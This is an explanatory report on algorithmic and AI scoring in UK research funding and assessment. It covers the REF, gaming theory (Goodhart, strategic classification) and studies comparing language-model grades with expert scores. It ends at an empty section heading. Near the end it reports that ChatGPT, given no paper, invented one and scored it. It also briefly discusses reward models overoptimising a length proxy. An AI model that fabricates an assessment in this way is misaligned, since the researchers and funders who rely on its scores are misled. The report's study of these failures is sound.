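# Algorithmic scoring in research funding and researcher assessment: accountability, gaming and safeguards

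## What algorithmic scoring of research is and where it enters funding decisions

Algorithmic scoring of research means using a fixed formula or a trained computer model to turn information about research or researchers into a number, rank or category. The information can be a list of publications, a count of citations (references in later papers to earlier ones) or the full text of a grant proposal. Public funders and universities use these scores to help decide who gets research money, posts and promotion. The main alternative is peer review, in which experts in the same field judge the research or proposal themselves, though the two methods are often combined.

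Many scores start from an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands for research quality. The usual indicator is a citation count. The h-index combines citations with output. It is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least 4 citations but fewer than five have at least 5. Someone with a single paper with a thousand citations has an h-index of 1, so an indicator can differ greatly from what most people mean by quality.

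### Grants, block funding and careers

Public research money reaches universities by two main routes. For a project grant, a researcher or team proposes future work, and a funder chooses among the proposals. Block funding goes to the university as a whole based on its past work, and the university decides how to spend it. When a government divides block funding according to an assessment of past research, the system is called performance-based research funding. The UK's version is the Research Excellence Framework (REF). Australia and New Zealand ran comparable systems but recently dropped them, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector*.

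A bad score does different damage on each route. A block grant depends on an average over many papers, so random errors in the scores of single papers partly cancel out, though a consistent bias against one discipline would not. A grant decision concerns one proposal, so an applicant whose score is wrongly low loses out. The same is true of the third use of scoring, deciding which individuals may apply for a professorship, get hired or get promoted. These career decisions are linked to funding, since a university whose income depends on a score has a reason to hire people who raise it.

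### Five kinds of scoring

A publication formula gives points for publications and converts the points into money, without anyone reading the publications to work out the award. Suppose a ministry has £10 million to divide between two universities, and gives one point for an ordinary journal article and three for an article in a journal on its list of leading titles. The first university published 200 ordinary articles and 50 in leading journals, earning 350 points. The second published 300 and 10, earning 330. The first gets about £5.15 million and the second about £4.85 million.

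Citation thresholds apply to individual researchers. For example, a national board might require anyone who wants to become a professor of chemistry to have an h-index of at least 12. A candidate with an h-index of 11 would be ineligible, however good their papers are.

A statistical model can learn a scoring rule from past scores instead of having one written in advance. Developers record features of papers that experts have already scored, such as citations, the number of authors and the words in the abstract. Software then finds the weighting of those features that best reproduces the experts' scores, and applies it to papers that no expert has scored. The UK's funding bodies commissioned a group at the University of Wolverhampton to study whether machine learning could streamline research assessment. Jisc's *Evaluating research assessment* describes the project as covering stages from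 the allocation of papers to "assessment itself". Such a model can only be as fair as the scores it learns from. In the 2021 REF, papers by people with some equality-related characteristics were less likely to get high scores, according to UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*. That alone does not prove the panels were biased, and some of the groups were too small for firm conclusions, but a model trained on those scores could well repeat the pattern.

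A language model, an AI system trained on text, can read a paper or proposal and return a score with reasons. A university might give one the REF's quality definitions and a draft article and ask for a grade. Richard Watermeyer and colleagues at Bristol studied 16 UK universities and found that generative AI, which includes language models, was widely used to prepare for the REF, in some places to review and score the university's own research. The reasons a model gives read like a referee's report, but they are also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the score.

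Keyword and text classifiers sort documents into categories by the words in them. The crudest version searches grant abstracts for words on a list and flags every match. A list that includes "bias" would flag both a study of racial bias in hiring and one on the bias of a statistical estimator. A trained classifier weighs many words together and should make fewer such mistakes.

### From informing a panel to deciding alone

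A score's effect on a person depends on the kind of score and on how much decision-makers rely on it. Where they rely on it least, the score informs a panel that makes its own judgement. Citation data play this role in the REF, but only in some subjects. Roberts (2026) notes in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* that the science and medicine panels will use them in different ways, that only one social science sub-panel will use them, and that the arts and humanities panels will not use them.

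Funders can give scores a larger role by using them to sort applications, including in triage, which removes some applications before full expert review. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), includes a case study of the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain and its use of AI to score grant proposals before review. At the far end of the range, the score alone determines the outcome.

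Publication formulas normally belong at the deciding end, because their results directly determine funding. A citation threshold officially only sorts, since a committee still judges everyone above it, but the threshold alone decides the outcome for everyone below. Statistical models and language models have mostly been used to inform and sort, and few specialists publicly argue for anything more. Newman-Griffis and colleagues explain that their title is not a call for automated funding decisions ("far from it"). A keyword classifier is a sorting tool as long as somebody reads the flagged grants before acting on them. Otherwise, it makes the decision.

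So the same software can move along the scale without any change to its code. Reviewers with an hour for each file can treat its score as one more opinion, while those with five minutes will probably adopt it. The boundary between assisting and deciding is also harder to draw than official policies suggest. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows generative AI to assist with "submission modelling and editorial drafting" for the REF, but rules it out for decisions on research quality and selection. Yet modelling a submission seems to require some estimate of how good each paper is.

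### How the Research Excellence Framework works

The REF is the largest example discussed below, and it combines judgement with formula. Research England manages it on behalf of all four UK higher education funding bodies, of which it is one. Rounds finished in 2014 and 2021. For the next round, universities have until 24 November 2028 to submit, and the results, due in December 2029, will inform funding from the 2030–31 academic year.

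REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), which the REF team finalised in November 2026, divides research into 34 subject areas, each with its own sub-panel of experts. Universities make a submission in each area where they are active. Research outputs, such as articles and books, carry 55% of the weight, and case studies of the effects of research outside the university carry 25%. Statements about strategy, people and research environment, along with data on research income and doctoral degrees, carry the remaining 20%.

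The panels grade all this on a four-star scale. They judge outputs on originality, significance and rigour. REF 2014's *Assessment criteria and level definitions* defines four stars as "world-leading", three as "internationally excellent", two as "recognised internationally" and one as "recognised nationally". Work that falls below one star or does not count as research is unclassified. The panels have since agreed on a shared interpretation of the scale across disciplines, but REF 2029 (2026) said this did not change the quality expected at each level.

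After the judging, each element gets a profile showing what share of the work reached each level, and the overall profile is the weighted average of these. If a history department has 40% of its outputs, 60% of its impact and 20% of its environment rated four stars, its overall four-star share is 0.55 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.20 × 20, or 41%. The department doesn't fully control this result, because 60% of the environment score comes from a statement that the university writes once for all its departments. That statement accounts for 12% of every department's overall result.

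These profiles guide how around £2 billion of public money is allocated each year. AI will not set the grades in 2029. Roberts reads the final guidance as allowing the assessment process to use AI only for internal administration. A sudden change is also unlikely in the following round. Catriona Firth of Research England said that, given how much money is at stake, there would be nothing "completely radical and different until we have tested it" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment*, 2026).

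### Why automation attracts funders

UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, which includes Research England) estimated that the 2021 REF cost £471 million. Universities spent £430 million preparing their submissions, panel members' time cost £24 million, and the funding bodies spent £17 million directly. Technopolis, the consultancy that produced the estimate, puts this at about £3 million per institution over a seven-year cycle, or £6,000 for each researcher in the exercise.

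It is less clear how fast the cost is growing. Times Higher Education's *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise* (2023) compared the total with an estimate of £246 million for 2014. UKRI says the universities' share rose by about 50%, but warns that a change of method makes the two rounds hard to compare. The number of staff in the exercise also rose by 46%, from 52,000 to 76,000, so on UKRI's figure the universities' cost per person hardly changed.

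Most of that sum has little to do with panels reading papers. By Technopolis's count, the panels reviewed 185,594 outputs and 6,781 impact case studies, and their time cost £24 million. Even if all of that is charged to the outputs, each output cost about £130 to assess, and replacing every panel member with a free machine would save about 5% of the total. Universities spent far more internally. Times Higher Education reported from the same study that spending at the level of subject units came to £284 million, most of it for the time senior academics spent choosing which researchers, outputs and impact stories to put forward. Automation would cut the total substantially only if it replaced this internal selection, or if the funding bodies assessed everything and left universities nothing to choose. UKRI estimated that simpler rules, such as drawing staff data from existing records and asking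 for fewer case studies, could also save nearly £100 million.

The argument from cost is stronger for project grants than for the REF. Running the REF takes 3 to 4% of the money it distributes, whereas UKRI puts the figure for project funding at around 12%. In September 2026 UKRI also reported very high numbers of applications for some schemes, with "intense competition and low success rates". It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, and AI-assisted assessment is one of the options it is exploring. Generative AI may well make the volume problem worse, since it makes proposals quicker to write but does not by itself make them quicker to review.

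Some of the interest in algorithmic scoring comes from wanting better information about research, not from wanting to save money. Ben Steyn, co-head of the UK Metascience Unit, a public body that studies how science works, complains that peer review is subjective as well as slow and costly, and that citations are a poor proxy for quality. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) describes Steyn's plan for a "basket" of new AI-driven indicators, which would extend earlier work on novelty to qualities such as rigour and impact. If the indicators worked, the better information might be worth having even if assessment cost just as much.

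### Accountability to the public and to the person scored

Accountability is a decision-maker's duty to give reasons, answer questions and correct errors. A funder owes it to the public, whose money it spends, and to the people it scores, whose work and careers depend on the result. A system can do well on one of these duties while failing the other, though people often talk as if they were the same.

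A university might run a historian's new article through a language model, get back two stars and leave the article out of its REF submission. When the results appear, any taxpayer can look up how much of the department's work reached each star level, how large the department is and what the panels thought of the state of the field. That is a fairly full account of where the money went, but it doesn't help the historian, because the score that mattered came from inside the university and the national panel never saw the article. Even a colleague whose article was submitted learns only what share of the department's outputs got four stars, not which ones. At the national level this is partly by design, since REF 2029 is moving away from assessing individuals, but someone still has to choose which individuals' articles to submit.

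Anyone can recompute a score from a published formula and point out a missing publication, but the formula gives no reason to think the research was good. The owner of a trained model may be able to show the public that its scores agree well with experts' on average, yet be unable to tell a researcher why a particular paper got two stars.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Validation studies test whether automated scores agree with experts' scores for the same papers or proposals. They often report a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how similarly two sets of scores order the items. These studies cannot show how well automated scores would agree with experts' scores once they were used in real decisions, because the people who wrote the papers or proposals had no reason to write for a machine. UKRI's planned trial of AI on past applications will have the same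 limitation.

Evidence on the effect of rewards has to come from other sources. Theory can explain why people would game a score, meaning raise it without raising the quality it is meant to measure, and under what conditions a score stops being informative. It can't show how common gaming is. In experiments, researchers can change a paper's wording without changing the research and see whether the score moves. This can show that a trick works, but not whether anyone uses it. Records of national systems show what universities and researchers did after money or jobs came to depend on a formula. It is hard to tell whether the formula caused these changes, because a country that introduces one often changes its budget and hiring rules in the same few years.

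Case reports can show that a particular decision went wrong and how, but the cases that reach the newspapers are not a random sample. Surveys and interviews are better for finding out what researchers believe, fear and are willing to admit, though they probably undercount anything embarrassing. Statutes and court rulings establish what a rejected applicant may demand from a funder, but not whether the applicant will get it. Only a trial that compares decisions with and without a safeguard can show that the safeguard helps, and even then the result applies only to that funder, that scheme and that year's applicants.

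## Why scores that carry money get gamed

The idea that a measure stops working once people steer by it comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. Of the several measures of money, each country chose the one that had followed incomes most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures that countries had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a repost of his own account, Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that came from limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it.

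A statistical regularity can be real, but *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that it depends on the institutions in place when people collected the data. Suppose that for twenty years better chemists did get more citations, and nobody paid them by the citation. The data then cannot show whether the link would hold once a formula tied funding to citations. Goodhart's law predicts that it would weaken, though it doesn't predict how much or how fast.

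Goodhart also argued that authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may not act when they see someone manipulating the outcome. A ministry that has promised more research from a new formula has little reason to look closely at a sudden rise in publications.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, but as FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* notes, the sentence was about examinations. The more everyone expects an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes between students. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. A citation threshold that almost every candidate clears would be just as useless for choosing between them.

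The American psychologist Donald Campbell published a similar law in the same decade, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says he arguably did so first. Campbell's law says that the more an indicator counts in social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Corrupting the indicator and distorting the activity are separate harms. In a teaching experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test, which spoiled both the test as a measure and the teaching. In research, a needless self-citation mostly spoils the citation count. Splitting one good study into four thin papers spoils the publication count and also gives other researchers more papers to read.

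### Scores that fail without any gaming

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms by which a measure and a goal diverge, some of which require no bad behaviour. The simplest, which they call regressional, comes from noise. If a score is quality plus random error, the papers at the top are there partly by luck. With bell-shaped distributions and as much variation in the error as in quality, a paper that scores 2 points above the average is typically only 1 point above it in quality. No inexact measure avoids this, so a funder's winners would tend to be somewhat worse than their scores suggest even if every applicant were honest. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects, fairly, that this doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about.

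Extremal failure happens when a relationship holds in the ordinary range but not beyond it. Someone who publishes four papers a year may well be contributing more than someone who publishes two, but it would be rash to assume that someone who publishes eighty is contributing more still.

Causal failure is the kind most relevant to trained models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that learn to predict ratings of text, gives the example of length. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a model can learn to give high scores to length. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then yields longer answers that are no better. A model trained on REF grades could learn to favour long reference lists in the same way.

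The remaining mechanism, adversarial failure, involves other people acting on the score to pursue their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here. Gaming belongs here too, although people often game a score through one of the other weaknesses. For example, an author who discovers that a model rewards long reference lists will supply one. So if a score agrees less well with expert judgement after a funder adopts it, gaming is only one possible explanation. Establishing it requires evidence that researchers changed what they did.

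### When the formula counts only part of the job

Honest researchers can also respond to a formula in ways its designers would regret. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer and a worker whose several tasks compete for the same time and attention. Paying more for one task draws attention away from the rest. The paper's leading example is paying teachers by test scores, which critics said would lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In a university, a publication formula counts articles but not repeating a colleague's experiment or training a doctoral student. Under the model, researchers would produce more articles, all of which might be sound, and do less of the other work.

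Rewarding what can be measured can draw so much effort away from what can't that it is better to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care goes into the work, and a job done without care is worth nothing. If the builder finds both kinds of attention equally demanding, any bonus for punctuality moves all the attention to punctuality, so the owner does better to pay a flat fee. The argument assumes that builders will do some work without a bonus because, up to a point, they like working. That assumption probably fits researchers better than it fits most people.

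The argument could fail on its other assumption, that the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when one task makes another easier, the case for rewarding the measurable one gets stronger. Writing up an experiment for publication may make a researcher check the data properly, in which case a publication formula would encourage checking too. The model therefore predicts harm only to the extent that publishing crowds out work the formula doesn't count, and that could easily differ between history and chemistry.

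### A worked example

Gaming is a further task, one that is worth nothing to the funder. The following model is an invented illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A researcher puts in real effort q and gaming effort g, and gets a score of q + 0.5g. Each point of score pays w. Real effort costs the researcher q²/2 and gaming costs g²/(2c), where a higher c means cheaper gaming. The researcher chooses q and g to make this as large as possible:

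w(q + 0.5g) − q²/2 − g²/(2c)

One more unit of real effort earns w and costs about q, so the researcher stops at q = w. One more unit of gaming earns 0.5w and costs about g/c, so the researcher stops at g = 0.5wc. With w = 2 and c = 1, the researcher does 2 units of real effort and 1 unit of gaming, for a score of 2.5, of which gaming supplies 20%. If the cost of gaming falls to a quarter (c = 4), the researcher does 4 units of gaming and the same 2 units of real effort. The score rises to 4, and gaming supplies half of it.

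Now suppose that both kinds of effort draw on one pool, at a total cost of (q + g)²/2. An extra unit of effort adds the same cost whether it goes to research or gaming, so the researcher puts all of it into whichever earns more. Gaming earns half a point per unit, so nobody does it, but if it earned 1.5 points, nobody would do research.

| Case, with w = 2 | Real effort | Gaming | Score | Share of score from gaming |
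|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate costs, c = 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Separate costs, c = 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| One pool, gaming earns 0.5 per unit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| One pool, gaming earns 1.5 per unit | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 100% |

The researcher who does no research has the highest score in the table. The two versions also differ in the warning a funder would get. If gaming and research draw on separate effort, gaming grows steadily as it gets easier, and a funder could watch it grow. If both draw on one pool of effort, researchers don't game at all until gaming earns more than research, and then they switch to it all at once. Real life is presumably a mixture. Rewording an abstract to score better with a language model takes an afternoon out of a year's research, whereas writing four safe papers can use up the year that a risky one would have needed.

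In the version with separate costs, the share of the score that comes from gaming is c/(4 + c), which does not depend on the reward w. Halving the money would therefore halve both gaming and research, and leave that share unchanged. This result depends on the shape of the cost curves and does not hold in general. To get a cleaner score, the funder has to raise the cost of gaming or make it less productive. Audits are one way to do that, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that models of gaming have neglected the risk of being audited.

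Unequal access to gaming also matters. If everyone can game equally easily, the ranking stays the same and the same people get the money, though much work is wasted. But a colleague who does 3 units of real research and refuses to game scores 3, and loses to the researcher in the second row, who did only 2 units.

Scoring on several indicators can change which kind of effort raises a score most. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study an evaluator who sees the results of effort but not the effort itself. In another invented example, a unit of effort spent on real research adds 1 point to a citation score and 1 point to a panel's grade. The same effort adds 1.5 points to the citation score alone if spent on self-citation, or 1.5 points to the grade alone if spent on cosmetic polishing. If a funder looks only at citations,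 self-citation raises a researcher's score most. If the funder averages the two scores, a unit of real research adds 1 point and a unit of either trick adds 0.75.

Changing the weights does not always work. If each trick added 2.5 points, a researcher could split one unit of effort between them and gain 1.25 points on both indicators, more than honest work would add to either. No choice of weights would then make honest work the better option. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that if people can convert the effort an evaluator wants into other effort that improves their measured results, no sensible rule will get them to make the wanted effort. If they can't, a simple weighted sum is enough. A funder with a gaming problem may therefore need different indicators rather than a new formula for combining the old ones.

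### Thresholds and the jury's next move

A threshold creates a different incentive from a payment per point, because a higher score helps only if it moves a person across the line. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game with two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may alter the features that Jury will look at, but doing so subtracts from Contestant's payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change that turns rejection into acceptance whenever it subtracts less than 2. Jury wants to classify people by their original features.

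Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success. Parents can improve their child's chances by buying books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as behaviour within the rules, whereas in research assessment the term usually also covers outright fraud.

Jury's best reply is to allow for the gaming in advance. The board in the earlier example asks its chemistry professors for an h-index of 12. If any candidate can easily add 2 through self-citation and favours from friends, those who really have 10 or 11 get through. Raising the bar to 14 restores the board's accuracy, because candidates who really have 12 can still reach it and those with 11 cannot. But candidates with 12 now have to game the score to get what the board wanted to give them anyway, and those who refuse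 lose out. Jury's payoff leaves out that harm. Raising the bar also works only if everyone can add about the same amount. No single bar is right for both a candidate with a large group of obliging co-authors and one who works alone.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can learn a nearly ideal rule from examples when the costs of changing features follow a fairly simple pattern. For general costs the problem is computationally intractable, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can find even a rule that small changes cannot improve. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had only rough estimates of what each change would cost the spammer. A research funder would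 need similar estimates of what an extra citation costs scientists in many different positions.

The Contestant in that model can only fake. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) adds the option of really improving, which takes more effort than manipulation but always works, whereas manipulation may fail. In every version of the 2025 model, the people closest to the threshold choose manipulation. Whether those further away improve depends on how much effort each option takes and how effective it is. Moving the threshold doesn't change this general pattern. If the model applies to researchers, odd citation behaviour should cluster among candidates just short of the threshold. That prediction can be tested, which is one reason to look at self-citation in Italy, where careers came to depend on citation thresholds.

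### Whether to publish the formula

Jury publishes its rule because the model requires it, but a real funder can choose whether to publish. Publishing the formula lets rejected applicants check their scores, but it also shows every future applicant what to aim at.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the case for secrecy to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to keep civil service candidates from knowing which parts of the syllabus an examination would cover, so that they would have to learn all of it. They also describe how US law schools, knowing the published weights of a well-known ranking, cut full-time student numbers to raise median admission scores and created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

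In one model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer does not. If the employer publishes a single formula, the worker puts too much effort into the easier task. So the employer announces two possible formulas, each favouring a different task, and chooses between them at random. Suppose a university faces two equally likely rules, one giving 80% of the weight to citations and 20% to expert grades, and the other the reverse. If it scores 100 on citations and 20 on grades, it ends up with either 84 or 36. If it scores 60 on both, it gets 60 under either rule. The average is the same, but a university with salaries to pay will prefer the certain 60.

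Hiding the weights works only if the people being scored dislike risk and the funder needs a balance between the tasks. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open scheme does better if either condition fails, or if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier. Hidden weights always put extra risk on someone. A university can spread that risk over hundreds of staff, but a lecturer with one chance at promotion cannot.

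Opponents of secrecy doubt that scoring rules stay secret. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from who got accepted, although they concede that some classifiers may perform well only in secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that until a rule leaks to everyone, it favours the insiders who already know it. Secrecy may be even less effective with a language model, because a university could practise on a different one. If wording that raises one model's score also raises another's, hiding the funder's choice of model would protect very little.

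Secrecy also weakens the incentive to do useful work. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who only partly understand the rule they face, because it is too complex or is kept private. Such people may misdirect their effort even when they mean to improve. Whatever its effect on the quality of the scores, secrecy makes errors very hard to contest, because someone who doesn't know that a formula counts conference papers can't complain that it missed three of them.

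Under Ederer and colleagues' scheme, everyone knows both formulas beforehand and only the draw between them is uncertain, so the funder could publish the result afterwards, along with each applicant's data. That would keep most of the deterrent and let people check their scores. This seems better than permanent secrecy, at least for block funding. However, a random draw would be a strange way to decide whether someone becomes a professor, and the scheme would not deter gaming that works under both formulas.

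### Telling improvement from gaming

Some defenders of scoring would say that these responses show it is working. A government that pays universities for better research wants them to respond, and a score they couldn't influence would give them no reason to. Kleinberg and Raghavan make this point against earlier models that assumed all strategic effort was bad. They borrow a list of seven kinds of test preparation from Daniel Koretz, who studied school testing. Supporters of tests hope teachers will work harder, work more effectively and teach more, and nobody wants them to cheat. The other three kinds, reallocation, alignment and coaching, are harder to judge. For example, a department that hires in fields where citations come quickly is reallocating. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the funder meant to pay for, which funders don't always state.

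*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes earlier work by Harris and colleagues in which real improvement carries over into later rounds and gaming does not. This suggests a test for research in which experts grade papers from before and after the reward was introduced, without knowing the dates or the scores. If the experts' grades rise along with the scores, at least some of the gain is real, but if only the scores rise, gaming is the likelier explanation. In the worked example, a judge who gave no credit for gaming would mark the researcher in the second row down from 4 to 2, the same value as before gaming became easy.

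Simply withdrawing the money would be a poor test, since people may work less hard when the pay stops, and in the worked example real effort and gaming both fall as w falls. The experts who grade blind also have to avoid relying on the same signals as the score, or a well-placed reference list will impress them too. Because they see only the papers, someone also has to check what happened to the replications and the doctoral students to detect the harm that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

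We can't tell from theory alone how large any of these effects are. In the worked example, gaming supplies a fifth of the score or all of it, depending on numbers that were made up. More abstract results also depend on facts that theory can't supply. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing a measure too far is merely useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. It proves that which form applies depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. To apply this to citations, we would need to know how often heavily cited papers are worthless, and how much more often they would be if citations earned money. Answering that requires records such as Australia's, from the years when its universities were paid according to how many publications they produced.

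## How closely automated scores match expert scores

Gaming can only spoil a score that meant something to begin with. Validation studies check this by comparing automated scores with experts' scores.

### Experts as the yardstick

Expert scores are an inconsistent benchmark because experts often disagree with one another. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) obtained reviewers' scores for 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The average rank correlation between two reviewers' scores was only 0.24. They also cite an earlier analysis of about 4,000 social science proposals, in which the correlation was 0.2.

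Averaging several reviewers' scores improves reliability, but agreement remains limited. If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, the average of three reviewers would correlate at about 0.49 with the average of three others, according to a standard formula. A machine that reproduced the average opinion of the whole field would still correlate at only about 0.70 with the average of any particular three reviewers. A correlation well below 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that a machine scores applications badly.

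A high correlation with expert scores does not show that an automated score is good, since experts can share a mistake. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed that reviewers for the Swedish Medical Research Council had given women lower scores than equally productive men. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) ran language models on 142 of the fellowship proposals from that data. A model that agreed perfectly with the original reviewers would have reproduced their bias, and a fairer model would have looked less accurate.

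A project's outcome does not prove whether it was reasonable to fund. Thelwall and colleagues point out that a vaccine project may fail because of unexpected side effects and still have been a reasonable choice for funding.

### Citations and earlier statistical models

*The Metric Tide* (2015), an independent review led by James Wilsdon, compared citation counts and other indicators with the REF 2014 panels' scores for individual outputs. The agreement was too weak for indicators to replace the panels, and it varied a lot between fields. Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman (2019) objected that agreement should be measured for whole institutions, because the REF funds universities rather than papers. At that level they found fairly good agreement in physics, clinical medicine and public health. The two findings can both be right, because an average over many outputs is less noisy than the score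 for a single one.

Italy's national evaluation agency graded a sample of articles twice, once with a formula based on citations and journals and once through expert review. Ancaiani and colleagues (2015) took the results as support for using both methods in the same national exercise. Alberto Baccini and Giuseppe De Nicolao (2016) re-examined the results and called the agreement fair at best in almost every field. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of grades agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Most values lay between 0.09 and 0.42. Agreement was higher in economics and statistics, but Baccini and De Nicolao argued that the agency had changed the procedure there so much that the result was worthless. Otherwise the two sides largely accepted the same numbers but disagreed about whether the two methods agreed closely enough.

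The Wolverhampton group's machine-learning study for the UK funding bodies, finished in 2022, used the REF panels' provisional scores for individual articles, which nobody has been able to do since. Its best models gave the same score as the panel for up to 72% of articles in the most favourable field. Always guessing the most common grade would also be right fairly often, because most REF outputs get three or four stars. In much of the humanities and social sciences, the models barely improved on such guessing.

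### REF articles and the departmental stand-in

The funding bodies then destroyed the scores of individual outputs for data protection reasons and published only each department's results, so later researchers have had to use a substitute for the individual scores. Thelwall (2025), in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, gave each article the average score of the department that had submitted it.

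Thelwall tested Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that a university can download and run on its own machines. For each of 104,187 articles, the model received a lightly edited version of the REF's instructions to panel members, the title, the abstract and a request for a score. Thelwall repeated this five times per article and averaged the results. The scores correlated positively with the departmental averages in all 34 subject areas, with a mean correlation of 0.24. ChatGPT 4o, a larger model, reached 0.29 on the same articles, and the cheaper ChatGPT 4o-mini reached 0.25. In most fields, ChatGPT's scores correlate more strongly with expert scores than citations do. ChatGPT can also score a paper as soon as it appears, whereas citations take years to build up.

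The low correlations of 0.24 to 0.29 are hard to interpret because departmental averages stand in for the articles' true scores. To use invented numbers, if true scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 stars and departmental averages had one of 0.25, the scores of a judge who rated every article perfectly would correlate with the departmental averages at only 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36, because good departments also submit weaker papers. This is why Thelwall calls the correlations underestimates.

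Using departmental averages in place of expert scores for each article can also overstate a model's accuracy. Rich departments tend to run large trials and use expensive equipment, and an abstract usually mentions both. A model that couldn't judge articles at all, but gave high scores to the kind of work that rich departments do, might do better in this test than a model that judged every article correctly. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, acknowledge that the method assumes an absence of bias. Departmental averages alone can't show whether that assumption holds.

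A model's answers vary, so it is asked several times and its scores are averaged. If ChatGPT gives an article three stars in 25 runs and four stars in five, the average of 3.17 suggests that the article is a little better than one that gets three stars every time. Thelwall and Yang looked for quicker methods, using ChatGPT 4o-mini on 96,800 REF articles. Using the probabilities that the model assigns internally to each possible score worked slightly better than averaging repeated answers. Asking the model to state the probabilities in words worked much worse. More than half the time, it gave the same answer of 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four.

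Consistency across runs does not indicate accuracy. Gemma gave the same score in all five runs for 95.7% of articles, but its correlations with expert scores were the lowest of the three models.

### Papers scored inside universities

The historian in the opening example lost out to a score from inside the university, so tests against internal ratings are especially relevant. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) used 58 articles from the University of Sheffield's Information School. Two colleagues had reviewed each article, and a senior team had then rated it on a four-level scale. ChatGPT 4o, ChatGPT 4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times in several formats. Their average scores correlated positively with the school's ratings, moderately for ChatGPT and more weakly for Gemini.

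The models were much worse at identifying weak work. ChatGPT 4o gave three articles that the school had rated at its lowest level averages between 3.03 and 3.17 stars, and some top-level articles got barely more. Gemini gave three stars in 95% of its runs on PDF files. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that authors tend to present their topic as important, and that a model that sees only the paper has little basis for discounting that claim. One human reviewer thought a study's findings could be useful where it was done but not noteworthy elsewhere, while the models described the same work as internationally excellent or just short of world-leading.

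Fletcher, Khan and Fletcher (2025), in *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education*, tested a larger set of 822 business and management papers that 11 institutions had submitted to the 2021 REF. ChatGPT 4.1 read the full texts and gave each a percentage score. Fletcher and colleagues then used the published results to set the boundaries between star ratings. For example, if the panel had rated 30% of a university's outputs four-star, they put the four-star boundary where the top 30% of ChatGPT's scores began. Across the 11 institutions, the boundaries were about 49, 59 and 69%.

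Fitting grade boundaries to a single university's results does not test accuracy, because any list of scores, even random ones, can be cut into the right proportions. Boundaries that worked at every university would be stronger evidence, but the one between three and four stars ranged from 63 to 77%, while most papers scored between 50 and 70%. Eighteen papers appeared in two universities' submissions, and 15 of them got the same grade both times. This is a check on consistency, and the result is not especially reassuring, because the other three got different grades even though the papers were the same.

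Fletcher and colleagues also report that in early trials through ChatGPT's public website, the paper being scored sometimes failed to reach the model, which then invented a paper and gave it a plausible score.

### Environment statements

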